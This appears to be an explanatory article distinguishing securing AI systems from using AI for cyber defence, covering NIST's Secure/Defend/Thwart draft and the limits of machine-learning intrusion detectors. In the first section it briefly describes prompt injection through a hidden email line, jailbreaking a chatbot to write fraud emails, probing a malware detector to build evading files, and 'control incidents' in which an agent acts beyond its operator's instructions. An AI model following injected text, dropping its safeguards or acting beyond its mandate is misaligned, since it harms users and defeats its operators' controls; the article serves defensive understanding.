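# Securing AI systems and using AI for cyber defence: two different problems and how to plan for both

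## Two problems called "AI security" and how to tell them apart

"AI security" can mean either using artificial intelligence (AI) to protect computers, networks and data, or protecting AI systems themselves against manipulation, leaks and misuse. These two kinds of work require different skills and have different signs of success, so anyone who plans, does or judges such work first has to know which kind it is.

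Suppose an insurance company has two projects. The first is a program that checks every staff login and flags suspicious ones, such as a login to a claims handler's account from a new country at three in the morning. The second is a chatbot on the company's website that answers customers' questions about their policies. To do this, the chatbot has to look up customer records, and it must never show one customer's records to another. The board has asked a single manager to handle "AI security" for both.

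The login project is an example of AI for cyber defence, which means using machine learning to protect computers, networks and data, whatever software they run. The AI protects staff accounts and whatever those accounts can open, and most of the thieves it should catch do not know it exists. The project fails if a thief gets in without being flagged, or if the AI flags so many honest employees that nobody looks at the flags any more.

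The chatbot needs protection because someone could type text, or plant it where the chatbot will read it, that makes the chatbot reveal a stranger's medical claim. Preventing this is an example of securing AI, which means protecting a machine-learning system, its data and its connections from attack or misuse. Progress on one project does little for the other. Even an excellent login model won't stop the chatbot from showing the wrong file to a customer who logged in legitimately, and fixing the chatbot's leaks won't help the company detect a stolen password.

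People often confuse both problems with a third, the AI-enabled attack, in which the attacker uses AI, whether or not the target contains any. For example, a criminal might have an AI system write an email in the style of the company's own IT desk, and a claims handler might reply with her password. The criminal could have written the email by hand, and the manager's two projects would look the same either way.

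### Models, systems, agents and alerts

In machine learning, a model is a program that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A computer, not a person, sets the weights through a process called training. It runs the program on many examples, compares each output with the one the builders wanted, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the login project, the examples might be a few years of past logins, each labelled according to whether it turned out to be harmless or a break-in. The result is a trained model, a program with fixed weights that is ready to process new logins.

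The login model is also a classifier: it outputs a label from a fixed list, here "normal" or "suspicious". Spam filters and many malware detectors are classifiers too. A model like this picks a label from its list even when none fits. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives the example of a model that sorts applicants for medical insurance into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. The model will still put a patient who is merely nearsighted in one of these groups, because it has no other output and nothing checks the input beforehand. This matters for security because attackers deliberately look for such inputs, which honest users submit only by accident.

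The insurer's chatbot is built on a language model, which is trained on a very large body of text and produces text in response to other text, called the prompt. Because the model can follow instructions in ordinary language, an attacker can write their own instructions and put them where the model will read them. A login classifier cannot be attacked this way. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploiting AI for Attacks* that conventional spam detectors and image classifiers are also immune, since they do not understand language.

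Schröer and colleagues also correct the habit of using "AI", "machine learning" and "language model" interchangeably, which confuses many discussions of the subject. Language models are a type of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks), and machine learning is itself only one part of AI. A weakness of language models is therefore not necessarily a weakness of AI in general.

The other habit is to call a whole product a model. In their example, ChatGPT is a software system that contains a language model and other parts that prepare the input, add instructions, run safety checks and format the answer. The insurer's chatbot is built the same way, with an added connection to the customer database. If a record leaks, the fault may lie in the model, the connection or the ordinary software around them, and a plan that covers only the model will miss the other two.

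An agent is a system of this kind that can act as well as answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) define agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. They add that an agent typically consists of at least one generative model and the software that gives it tools. The chatbot becomes an agent once the insurer lets it change an address or pay out a small claim.

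When the login model flags a login, it usually raises an alert rather than blocking the user. An alert is a notice that something may be wrong and that someone should look. Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems. The team spends much of its day on triage, which means deciding which alerts to close, which to investigate and in what order.

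### Three questions for sorting a case

With these terms in hand, three questions will sort most cases.

1. **What needs protecting?** If the answer is ordinary computers, accounts or networks, and machine learning does the protecting, the case looks like AI for cyber defence. If the answer is a machine-learning system, its data or its connections, it looks like securing AI.
2. **What does the attacker touch?** A thief who uses a stolen password or an infected laptop leaves the AI alone. A thief who works on the model's inputs, its training data, its weights or its tools is attacking the AI.
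3. **Whose failure counts as the loss?** Imagine the report after a bad day. Either the AI failed to catch damage that happened somewhere else, or the AI system itself gave something away or did something it should not have done.

If all the answers point to one problem, the case belongs there. If they point to both, it belongs to both and needs people who understand each. The questions deliberately leave out the attacker's own tools. Whether the attacker used AI is worth recording alongside the classification, but does not change it.

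The useful test is whether the attacker shapes the input to change the model's output. Asking only whether the attacker touches the model is too broad, because every login is an input to the login model, including a thief's login with a stolen password. A thief who simply logs in at three in the morning does not meet the test, but one who has learned what the model flags, and so waits until nine and connects through a computer in the right town, does. The line between the two is not sharp, and thieves cross it as they learn.

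Here are six cases.

| Case | What needs protecting | What the attacker touches | Whose failure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model ranks alerts for a hospital's SOC and puts a real break-in at the bottom | The hospital's network | A server, not the model | The ranking model's, for missing it | AI for cyber defence |
| A hidden line in an email makes an email assistant add three earlier emails to its summary | The assistant and the mailbox it can read | Text that the assistant's model reads | The assistant's, for giving mail away | Securing AI |
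| A caller with a cloned copy of the finance director's voice persuades a clerk to send money | The company's money | The clerk | The payment checks' | Neither job; an AI-enabled attack |
| An intruder uses an ordinary software bug to copy a model's weights from a server | The model | The server that holds it | The AI system's, of which the server is a part | Securing AI |
| A criminal talks a public chatbot out of its safety rules and has it write fraudulent emails to a school | The chatbot's safeguards, or the school's accounts | First the chatbot's input, then the school's staff | Depends on who is asking | Securing AI for the chatbot's provider; an AI-enabled attack for the school |
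| A malware author studies a malware detector and builds a file that the detector passes as harmless | The laptops, and the detector | The detector's input | The detector's, and the damage is on the laptops | Both problems |

The email assistant example comes from Schröer and colleagues, who use it to explain prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a language model reads and the model follows that text as an instruction. The attacker sends an email, which anyone may do, and the assistant follows the instructions in it, so the attacker does not need to break into anything.

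The cloned-voice fraud used AI, but it did not attack a machine-learning system, and no such system was protecting the money. The word "AI" may well mislead a company into thinking it has an AI security problem and looking for AI security products. A rule that the clerk must call back on a known number would have stopped the fraud, whether the caller used a cloned voice or was a human impressionist. The company might still buy a detector for synthetic voices, which would be using AI for cyber defence, but the attack alone does not require it.

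With the stolen weights, by contrast, the intruder's method is as old as networked computers and the repair is an ordinary software update, but the thing that needs protecting is a model. Some people use "AI security" to mean only keeping rival companies and foreign states from copying the most advanced models. That is one part of securing AI, and a company that has bought access to somebody else's chatbot may have no weights to lose. Papernot states that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it. People disagree about how far securing AI needs practices of its own, beyond good ordinary security.

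For the public chatbot, the third question separates the two problems. Schröer and colleagues use the term jailbreaking for writing prompts that get a model to bypass its safety mechanisms. For the company that runs the chatbot, a jailbreak is a failure of its own product. The school's problem is that its staff receive unusually well-written fraudulent emails, and it can do nothing about the jailbreak that produced them. The same events therefore give the company and the school different problems, and a discussion of them will make no progress until someone says whose loss is at issue.

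The malware detector is hard to sort because it is both a defence and a target. Schröer and colleagues recount how researchers probed a detector made by the antivirus company Kaspersky without seeing its internals. They submitted files, collected the detector's labels, trained a stand-in model on them, and used that model to develop malware that would evade detection. The laptop owner sees a defence that missed an attack, and would naturally ask what share of attacks it catches. But a share measured on last year's malware is a poor guide to how the detector will perform against an opponent who has studied it.

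Papernot explains that this turn is so damaging because nearly all machine-learning methods assume that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. That holds well enough for translation or the game of Go, but not for intrusion detection (spotting break-ins from network traffic), where attackers produce the important inputs and try to make them unlike the examples. Papernot adapts a saying of the economist Goodhart: "when a model becomes a target, it starts to be vulnerable." The harm can also spread beyond the model. He describes a controller that manages a whole network and has a built-in intrusion-detection model. If nobody can vouch for the model, the controller and the network may go down as well. Attacks on defenders' own models are thus a subject in themselves, and every organisation that adopts AI for cyber defence also takes on some of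 the problem of securing AI systems.

One kind of incident falls outside the questions because it has no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any adversarial source instructed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Strictly, this is neither an attack nor misuse, but in practice it belongs with securing AI, because limits on what an agent can reach help whether the agent was tricked or went too far on its own.

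### Secure, Defend and Thwart

NIST has been working on an official version of this division. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that organisations use to manage the risks to their computers and data, and in December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a supplement on AI. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) divide the field into three "Focus Areas" called Secure, Defend and Thwart. They decline to define AI and use the term broadly, for systems ranging from language models to expert systems and search engines.

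Secure corresponds to securing AI. It covers AI systems, their supply chains (including training data and training infrastructure), and the other systems and data they rely on. The examples are restaurants that use AI to forecast demand and take orders, power grids that use it to balance loads, customer-service departments that use it to handle the first contact, and insurance companies that use it to work out risks and premiums. Megas and colleagues justify treating AI separately on the grounds that its behaviour tends to depend more on context and to be harder to predict than that of other computer systems. They add that its vulnerabilities are harder to find and verify, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data, which makes them difficult to mitigate even once found.

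Defend covers the use of AI for cyber defence. The leading example is alert handling, where AI can separate real threats from noise in a large volume of alerts, pick out the most serious and suggest what to do during an attack. Megas and colleagues report that some teams are experimenting with groups of agents that look for attacks together, act against them and check one another's work. The list also includes incident reports, first-line requests at the security help desk, and forecasts of when equipment will reach the end of its life. These forecasts stretch the category, though they do help to keep unsupported machines off a network.

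Thwart deals with AI-enabled attacks, and the draft gives three main examples. Attackers use AI to write personal, plausible fraudulent messages, with faked audio and video if needed. They use it to generate new malware that detectors looking for known signatures will miss. They also use AI agents to run several phases of an attack, from scouting the target to stealing passwords and collecting data. According to Megas and colleagues, these attacks differ from older ones in their speed and scale, how easily adversaries can launch them, and the way AI lets them adapt. These are mostly differences of degree. A faster attack calls for a faster response but threatens the same things, which fits with leaving the attacker's tools out of the sorting questions.

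NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* slides condense the scheme further, describing Secure as "securing AI in the enterprise", Defend as "using AI to protect the enterprise" and Thwart as "protecting the enterprise from AI". The first two phrases are good shorthand. The third is loose because it leaves out the attacker, so a reader could take it to include the company's own agent running out of control.

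Megas and colleagues write that "each Focus Area enables the other two", and they explain some of how this works. When an organisation has secured its AI systems well, its AI-enabled defences can better find and respond to threats against those systems. The ordinary good practice that comes with Secure also supports resilience against AI-enabled attacks. Through Thwart, the organisation learns how adversaries use AI and therefore what it should build resilience against. They say less about the link between Defend and Thwart, noting only that Thwart builds on capabilities from the other two areas.

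The claim is also a little optimistic. Areas that enable one another can also create work for one another, since each new AI tool for defence is one more AI system to secure. Megas and colleagues acknowledge this when they mention new risks from using AI in defence. They also list, under Defend, the need to protect the actions of defensive AI from adversarial manipulation, with human checks and with confidence thresholds below which nobody should act on the output. By the three questions, this counts as securing AI, although the draft places it under cyber defence.

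The draft's tables suggest that the division makes a practical difference. The Cybersecurity Framework divides security into 106 desired outcomes, and Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each outcome in each area, from 1 (most urgent) to 3 (foundational, which they stress does not mean unimportant). Understanding the services that the organisation depends on gets a 1 under Secure, a 2 under Defend and a 3 under Thwart. Legal, regulatory and contractual duties get a 3 under Secure, a 1 under Defend and a 3 under Thwart. One consideration listed for Defend is that defensive tools take in logs and other sensitive data, which privacy rules cover.

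The insurance company should therefore take its login project to the lawyers early, because the project monitors employees. The chatbot should not wait either, despite the 3 under Secure, because it handles customers' records. Megas and colleagues call setting priorities subjective and expect organisations to adjust the numbers.

Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, said in NIST's announcement that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three." This is plainly right for Thwart, since criminals use AI against organisations whether or not those organisations use it themselves. For the other two it is a forecast, because the draft acknowledges that some organisations may not yet be using AI. A small firm without any has no AI to secure, at least until a supplier switches on an AI feature in software the firm already owns.

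The wording is not final. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and received more than 1,400, in 144 submissions. One theme was a wish for clearer descriptions of the three areas and how they relate, so even professional readers had trouble with the boundaries. NIST had already heard in its consultations that cybersecurity and AI practitioners overlap little and use different terms. It planned a fuller "initial public draft" for 2026, which the project's roadmap put after the spring sessions. On 12 May, NIST (2026) was still collecting views on how to make that draft more usable. It does not seem to have come out as of early December 2026, so the December 2025 text is the one to work from.

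### How the terms developed

Research in this area began before the terms now used to describe it. Schröer and colleagues date the first explorations of machine learning for intrusion detection to 1999. They date the first work on AI as a means of attack to 2008, when researchers proposed using machine learning to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. The study of attacks on machine learning grew from Barreno and colleagues' question of whether machine learning can be secure. For a long time, "machine learning and security" could refer to any of these three areas.

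In a keynote talk at AISec, a workshop on AI and security, in October 2018, Papernot said that his subject was the security and privacy of machine-learning systems, not the application of machine learning to existing security problems. He then considered what each of Saltzer and Schroeder's classic principles for designing secure computer systems would mean for a model. The distinction set the scope of his talk, but his own examples show how easily the two subjects overlap. Intrusion detection, the standard example of using machine learning for security, appears in the talk as a model that adversaries attack.

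Seven years later, Schröer and colleagues made another distinction, between AI as a target and AI as a weapon. They use "adversarial AI" to refer to an adversary exploiting weaknesses specific to a model, and "offensive AI" to refer to the deliberate use of AI to violate the security or privacy of any target, including another AI system. The terms sound so alike that academic papers and newspaper articles confuse them, and Schröer and colleagues list the resulting errors. Some writers use the terms interchangeably. Others assume that adversarial AI is always malicious, although defenders use the same techniques to harden their own models. Others think offensive AI must use adversarial techniques, although a criminal can clone a voice without attacking a model.

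The two overlap in jailbreaking, where an attacker defeats a chatbot's safeguards and then uses it against someone else. Language models can also search for new jailbreaks automatically, which makes AI both the weapon and the target in one attack. Neither pair of terms covers the whole field. Papernot's distinction leaves out attackers' use of AI, and the pair "adversarial" and "offensive" leaves out defenders' use of it, which Schröer and colleagues mention as the familiar, constructive side of the subject. NIST's three areas cover everything in both pairs.

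The latest change of wording is unrelated to either problem. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The new term also conflicts with existing usage, since AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while a federal document on "SI systems" may be about a customer-service chatbot.

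Both problems now come under the new label, "SI". The project page for the three focus areas is now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, with a focus on agents, and the announcement uses "SI" throughout. The categories have not changed. A search for US guidance on either problem has to include both abbreviations, because the profile's preliminary draft of December 2025 still uses "AI".

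## Detecting attacks with machine learning

The insurance company's login model is a detector, a program that reads a stream of events and raises an alert when one looks like an attack. A detector's detection rate is the share of real attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags by mistake. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, which depends on the network, not the detector. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Researchers often report the detection and false-positive rates, but people will keep reading the alerts only if precision is high enough, and it can be very low even when both of those rates look excellent.

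### Building a detector

The builders first decide what counts as one event and what to record about it. For the insurer, an event is one login, and the record might include the account, country, hour, device and number of failed attempts. Other detectors classify files, commands run on a server, or network flows (summaries of one exchange of data between two machines). If the logs omit the details that distinguish an attack from ordinary work, the detector cannot learn the difference from them.

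*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google uses machine learning to detect attacks. One version of its system detects reverse shells, commands that make a compromised machine connect to the attacker's server and hand over control. Google's systems log up to 250 billion events a day, far too many for even a small model to classify in time. The engineers therefore filter the events first with a deliberately loose text-matching rule. It lets through anything that might be a reverse shell, about 70,000 events a day, and the model classifies only those. Tightening the rule instead tends to miss real attacks. For example, requiring a pair of symbols that appears in one real attack but not in its harmless look-alike removes the false alert, but also misses every reverse shell written without those symbols.

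Next the builders choose between two ways of training the model. In supervised classification, they use labelled examples, such as the insurer's past logins. In anomaly detection, they use past activity they believe is harmless, and the model flags whatever differs from it.

Supervised classification suits attacks that recur in a recognisable form and have left plenty of examples, such as malware, fraudulent email and reverse shells. It tends to miss kinds of attack that are not in those examples. Anomaly detection suits cases where examples of the attack are few but normal activity is steady. It works well on a payroll server that runs the same ten programs every night, but poorly on a software developer's laptop, which has something new on it every day. An anomaly detector measures how unusual an event is, not how harmful it is. If a company opens an office in Lisbon, the first week of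 logins from Portugal will look suspicious even if they are all legitimate. Many organisations run both alongside signatures, which are fixed patterns of known attacks and involve no learning.

Labelled attacks are scarce, so Google's engineers had a language model write them. It produced 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless commands in about 20 minutes, with a second check on each. A human expert had earlier spent several days collecting 70 malicious and 3,500 harmless ones. Momeni and colleagues tested both training sets on a year of investigated alerts, using the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1. Training on the generated commands gave a score of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the expert's. The test contained only events that somebody had already investigated, so an attack that nobody noticed could not lower either score.

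The model can be simple. Momeni and colleagues compared a model that counts short runs of words with neural networks designed to represent what a command means, and the word-count model did at least as well. They attribute this to telltale fragments, which stand out in the counts but are blurred in a neural network's summary of a long command.

A trained detector usually gives each event a score, and somebody has to choose how high a score must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alerts. At Google, the person setting up the system states how many cases a day the staff can investigate, and a program finds the threshold that would have produced about that many on past logs.

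The right threshold depends on the number of events as well as on the detector. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages that served two kinds of user. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public store of Python packages, the researchers chose a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gave 2.18 false alerts and 2.48 real ones a day. For a large software company, they chose a nominal rate of 10%, but the company's products drew in only 1,596 package releases in 37 days. The detector wrongly flagged 46 of these, or 1.24 a day. That is about 3% of the releases, so the rate measured on one dataset did not carry over to another. No attacks on those packages occurred during the trial, so it could not show how many the detector would have caught.

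Once the detector is live, its alerts go to the SOC for triage, and the analysts' verdicts become new training examples. To measure the benefit, Momeni and colleagues ran two versions of the reverse-shell detector over a year of distinct commands, one trained once and the other retrained every day on the latest verdicts. The fixed version found 43 real attacks and raised 107 false alerts, a precision of 29%. The retrained version found the same 43 attacks and ten more, with 30 false alerts, a precision of 64%. Its training excluded verdicts older than 180 days so that it would keep up with changes in the network. Analysts only give verdicts on what the detector flags, so it learns little from the attacks it misses.

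### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day, 100 of which are attacks, and a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 99 of the attacks and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless events. Of the roughly 10,100 alerts, 99 are real, so the precision is just under 1%.

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

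precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top line is the share of all events that are correctly flagged attacks, and the bottom line is the share of all events that are flagged. Here *b* is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Because attacks are so rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one real alert a day and leaves precision at about 1%, while halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles it. For half the alerts to be real, there can be only 99 false alerts a day, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.001%.

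| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection at the turn of the century in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that no one would care when the alarm went off.

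That last step depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate, and Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security. He relied instead on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. When he compared published detectors with his requirement, several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The anomaly detectors did worst, while the best signature-based ones came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate and treated every intrusion as equally hard to detect. He also said that proving detectors could never meet the requirement would take just as much work.

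*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) shows that this arithmetic still holds for detectors of flooding attacks on industrial networks. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, every model tested on two of the datasets fell below 20% precision once fewer than one flow in a thousand belonged to an attack. On one dataset, the 1% limit meant about 7,400 false alerts an hour, and tightening it to 0.1% cut them to 313. The choice of limit mattered far more than the choice of model.

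Some researchers still present false-positive rates as good results when they are too high for any SOC to handle. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) describes a fall in the false-positive rate from 5.5% to 2% as a practical success, using the example of a network with 50,000 flows an hour. At 2%, the detector would still raise about 1,000 false alerts an hour on that network.

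### Why good results in the laboratory mislead

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many machine-learning intrusion detectors when hardly anyone used them. In *Outside the Closed World* they argued that finding attacks is unlike the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded. Machine learning is good at finding similarities, which is how a shop's recommendation system picks products like those a customer bought before. An anomaly detector has to recognise activity unlike any in its training data, which requires a nearly complete model of normal activity.

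Mistakes also do more harm in attack detection. A bad book recommendation loses a sale, whereas a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Harmless network traffic varies so much from hour to hour that a stable "normal" may not exist. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap": the detector flags unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Finally, testing is hard because real traffic is too private to publish and attackers adapt. Sommer and Paxson advised builders to pick a narrow target and understand why the detector gets its results, rather than give up on machine learning. Google's reverse-shell detector, which looks for one technique, fits that advice well.

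A decade later, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences for ten research pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper, a third helped to settle disputes, and they gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias, meaning data that does not represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least in part. Data snooping, meaning training with information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. Testing only in the laboratory, choosing unsuitable measures and neglecting attacks on the model itself each affected more than half.

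The 30 papers were prominent ones, not a random sample, so the percentages do not describe the whole literature. Less prominent work was probably no more careful, though. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors, and the 49 who replied all agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the faults. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list of faults before designing any experiment.

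Two of their experiments show how much a pitfall can matter. In one, they trained detectors of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, which is roughly the mix a careless researcher would get from the usual public collection. One detector found 96% of the malicious apps, but only 85% when those also came from Google's store. The web address of Google's store was among the features it relied on most, so it had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. Its accuracy (the share of all its verdicts that were right) fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.0%, so anyone checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

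The other experiment used traffic recorded from a network of household devices during an infection by the Mirai malware. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an elaborate neural-network detector found 88% of the attack traffic. A rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window found 99.6%. The infection was too conspicuous for the experiment to show whether the elaborate detector was worth having.

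Training on data from the future is a common form of data snooping. Researchers usually shuffle their examples before setting some aside for testing, so a detector may train on malware from 2018 and then be tested on malware from 2015. A detector in real use never has this advantage, which is large because malware comes in families, and training on one member of a family can help the detector recognise the others. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem and a related one, testing on an unrealistic mix of harmful and harmless programs.

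The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work on 259,230 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. It trained well-known detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. Without the two biases, performance fell by up to 50%. To remove the biases, it makes every training example older than every test example, draws the harmful and harmless examples from the same period, and keeps malware at a realistic share of the test. It also replaces the single score with one that summarises performance over the whole test period, so that a detector that starts well and then decays is not judged on its first month alone.

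### What detectors achieved in 2025 and 2026

The detectors that companies now run largely avoid the base-rate problem by using the model to check only a subset of events. Reverse shells make up a far larger share of the events that Google's loose rule selects than of the full logs. The model passes on about five of these events a day, and after the system merges duplicates, staff receive an average of 0.48 cases a day, or about one every two days. However, the model never sees attacks that the loose rule misses.

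*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that starts from incidents, which are groups of related alerts that other tools have raised. The agent gathers the surrounding activity into a timeline, uses a language model to propose explanations, and looks for evidence for and against each one. If it finds malicious activity that the existing alerts do not cover, it raises a new alert with a written account of what happened. This account partly closes the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson describe.

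Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80.1% correct. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, when there is little evidence and a break-in can look like an unusual but legitimate login. These are strong results for a product in daily use, but the starting point was favourable because someone or something had already noticed trouble. Freitas and Gharib also acknowledge that customer grades are sparse and unevenly spread.

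A separate test measured how much the agent misses. Experts took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts from one stage of each attack, and checked whether the agent could still find that activity in the logs. With a newer language model, it found about two thirds of the activity. Neither test covers attacks that set off no alert at all. A typical investigation also takes 28 minutes and costs about two dollars in model usage, so running one on each of 10 million daily events would be impractical.

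Uber uses a language-model detector to watch its employees' AI agents for signs of attack, so the system both uses AI for cyber defence and helps secure AI. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector caught 67% of 42 attacks on the paper's own benchmark and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. But 260 tasks are too few to show that the false-positive problem is solved. When a test produces no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which here is a little over 1%. Uber's system handles more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, so the result is compatible with over 100 false alarms daily. By the same rule, showing that a detector meets the 0.001% false-alarm rate in the worked example would take about 300,000 harmless events with no false alarms.

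Language models have more trouble when they read raw system logs. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on recordings of computers under attack. On the cleanest set of logs, average precision was 89% and the average false-positive rate was 0.008%. On a noisier set from the same research programme, precision fell to 61% and the false-positive rate rose sixteenfold. Some models became too cautious, while others flagged far too much.

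The test was easier than real work in one important respect. The researchers cut each recording to a known attack plus an equal stretch before and after it, but a SOC does not know in advance when to look. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what is possible now. Even the 0.008% rate would mean 800 false alerts a day in the worked example.

Anomaly detectors have performed worse outside the laboratory. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the published results of five leading detectors, then tested them on data from customers of two commercial security services. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen malicious item above a harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The average score was 61% on a real attack that hijacked cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency and 57% on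 a long-running theft of information.

In the second case, the intruder had arrived before the collection of training data began, so the detectors were trained on logs that included the attack as part of normal activity. One of the five detectors, which analyses the text of commands in detail, scored above 90% on both attacks, but it also raised nearly 40,000 false positives on the mining attack. Two attacks are a small sample, but the result fits Sommer and Paxson's warning about the variety of harmless behaviour.

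Another approach combines weak signs about the same person or device instead of judging each event separately. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company network modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Each sign has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and raises the current risk *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). A login from an unknown device (weight 0.4) and the use of a sensitive tool at night (weight 0.5) together give a risk of 0.7, which is enough for an alert, although neither would be alone.

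Canale then let the risk spread between linked accounts, devices and programs. With a limit of ten false positives a day, this raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% among those that crossed several systems. These are best-case results because the simulation records everything perfectly. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which come from a single source, Canale's detectors found the staged intrusions only once within the same limit.

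### Signs of a failing detector

A detector drifts when the network or the attacks change and no longer match its training data. One visible sign is a fall in precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real attacks. Google tracks precision over the latest 100 investigated cases for each detector. A falling detection rate is more dangerous because missed attacks produce no alerts, so a quiet week may mean either that the network is safe or that the detector is failing. Before deployment, staff can test for drift by training the detector on data up to a certain date and scoring it separately on each later month. After deployment, they should regularly stage harmless imitations of attacks and count how many the detector flags. An attacker who has studied the detector can also cause its detection rate to fall on purpose.

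It also helps to measure how much of today's activity the detector has never seen, which requires no labels. Xiao and colleagues measured this for individual programs. In commonly used public research data, less than a fifth of the activity was unfamiliar for over 96% of programs. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65%, and around 20% of programs had entirely unfamiliar activity.

A detector has failed if its alerts arrive faster than staff can read them, even if those alerts include every attack. A team can test for this by running the detector for a week on a network with no known attack, before anyone receives its alerts, and sorting the results by cause. When Xiao and colleagues did this on a computer whose activity changed daily, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items. Some of these false alarms came from rare but legitimate activity, such as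 a Windows program running over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Others came from new activity, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. Grouping similar programs, so that an analyst checks one from each group, cut the work by two thirds for one detector.

Teams should also test how many attacks a detector finds when its false positives are limited to a number they can handle. In Canale's simulation, a set of fixed signatures found 73% of attacks, but with 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, it found 1%. Teams should repeat the test as the organisation grows, because the share of attacks found within a fixed limit fell by half when the number of machines increased tenfold.

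A detector that scores well in the laboratory but poorly in the field has usually learned something about the test data that has little to do with attacks. Developers can check for this by keeping one whole source of data out of training, such as an office, a type of computer or a family of attacks, and testing on it. Canale trained a neural network on the raw contents of program files, and it found 99.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. He then held back from training all the harmless programs built with one common set of programming tools. When tested with those programs, the network could not detect any malware at a false-positive rate of 1% or less, because it had learned to recognise the tools. A simpler model, which used structural features of the files, still found 99.2%.

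The most convincing test is a live trial alongside the organisation's existing tools. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports a five-month trial. Investigators reviewed 173 alerts from the new model and found 23 real cases, a precision of 13.3%. They reviewed 1,925 alerts from the existing rules and found 71 real cases, a precision of 3.7%. The model raised 57.6% fewer alerts and found 19 real cases that the rules' high-priority queue had missed. But the rules found about three times as many real cases in total, so a team that switched them off because of their lower precision could have lost most of the cases it was catching.

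## Sorting alerts and responding to attacks with AI

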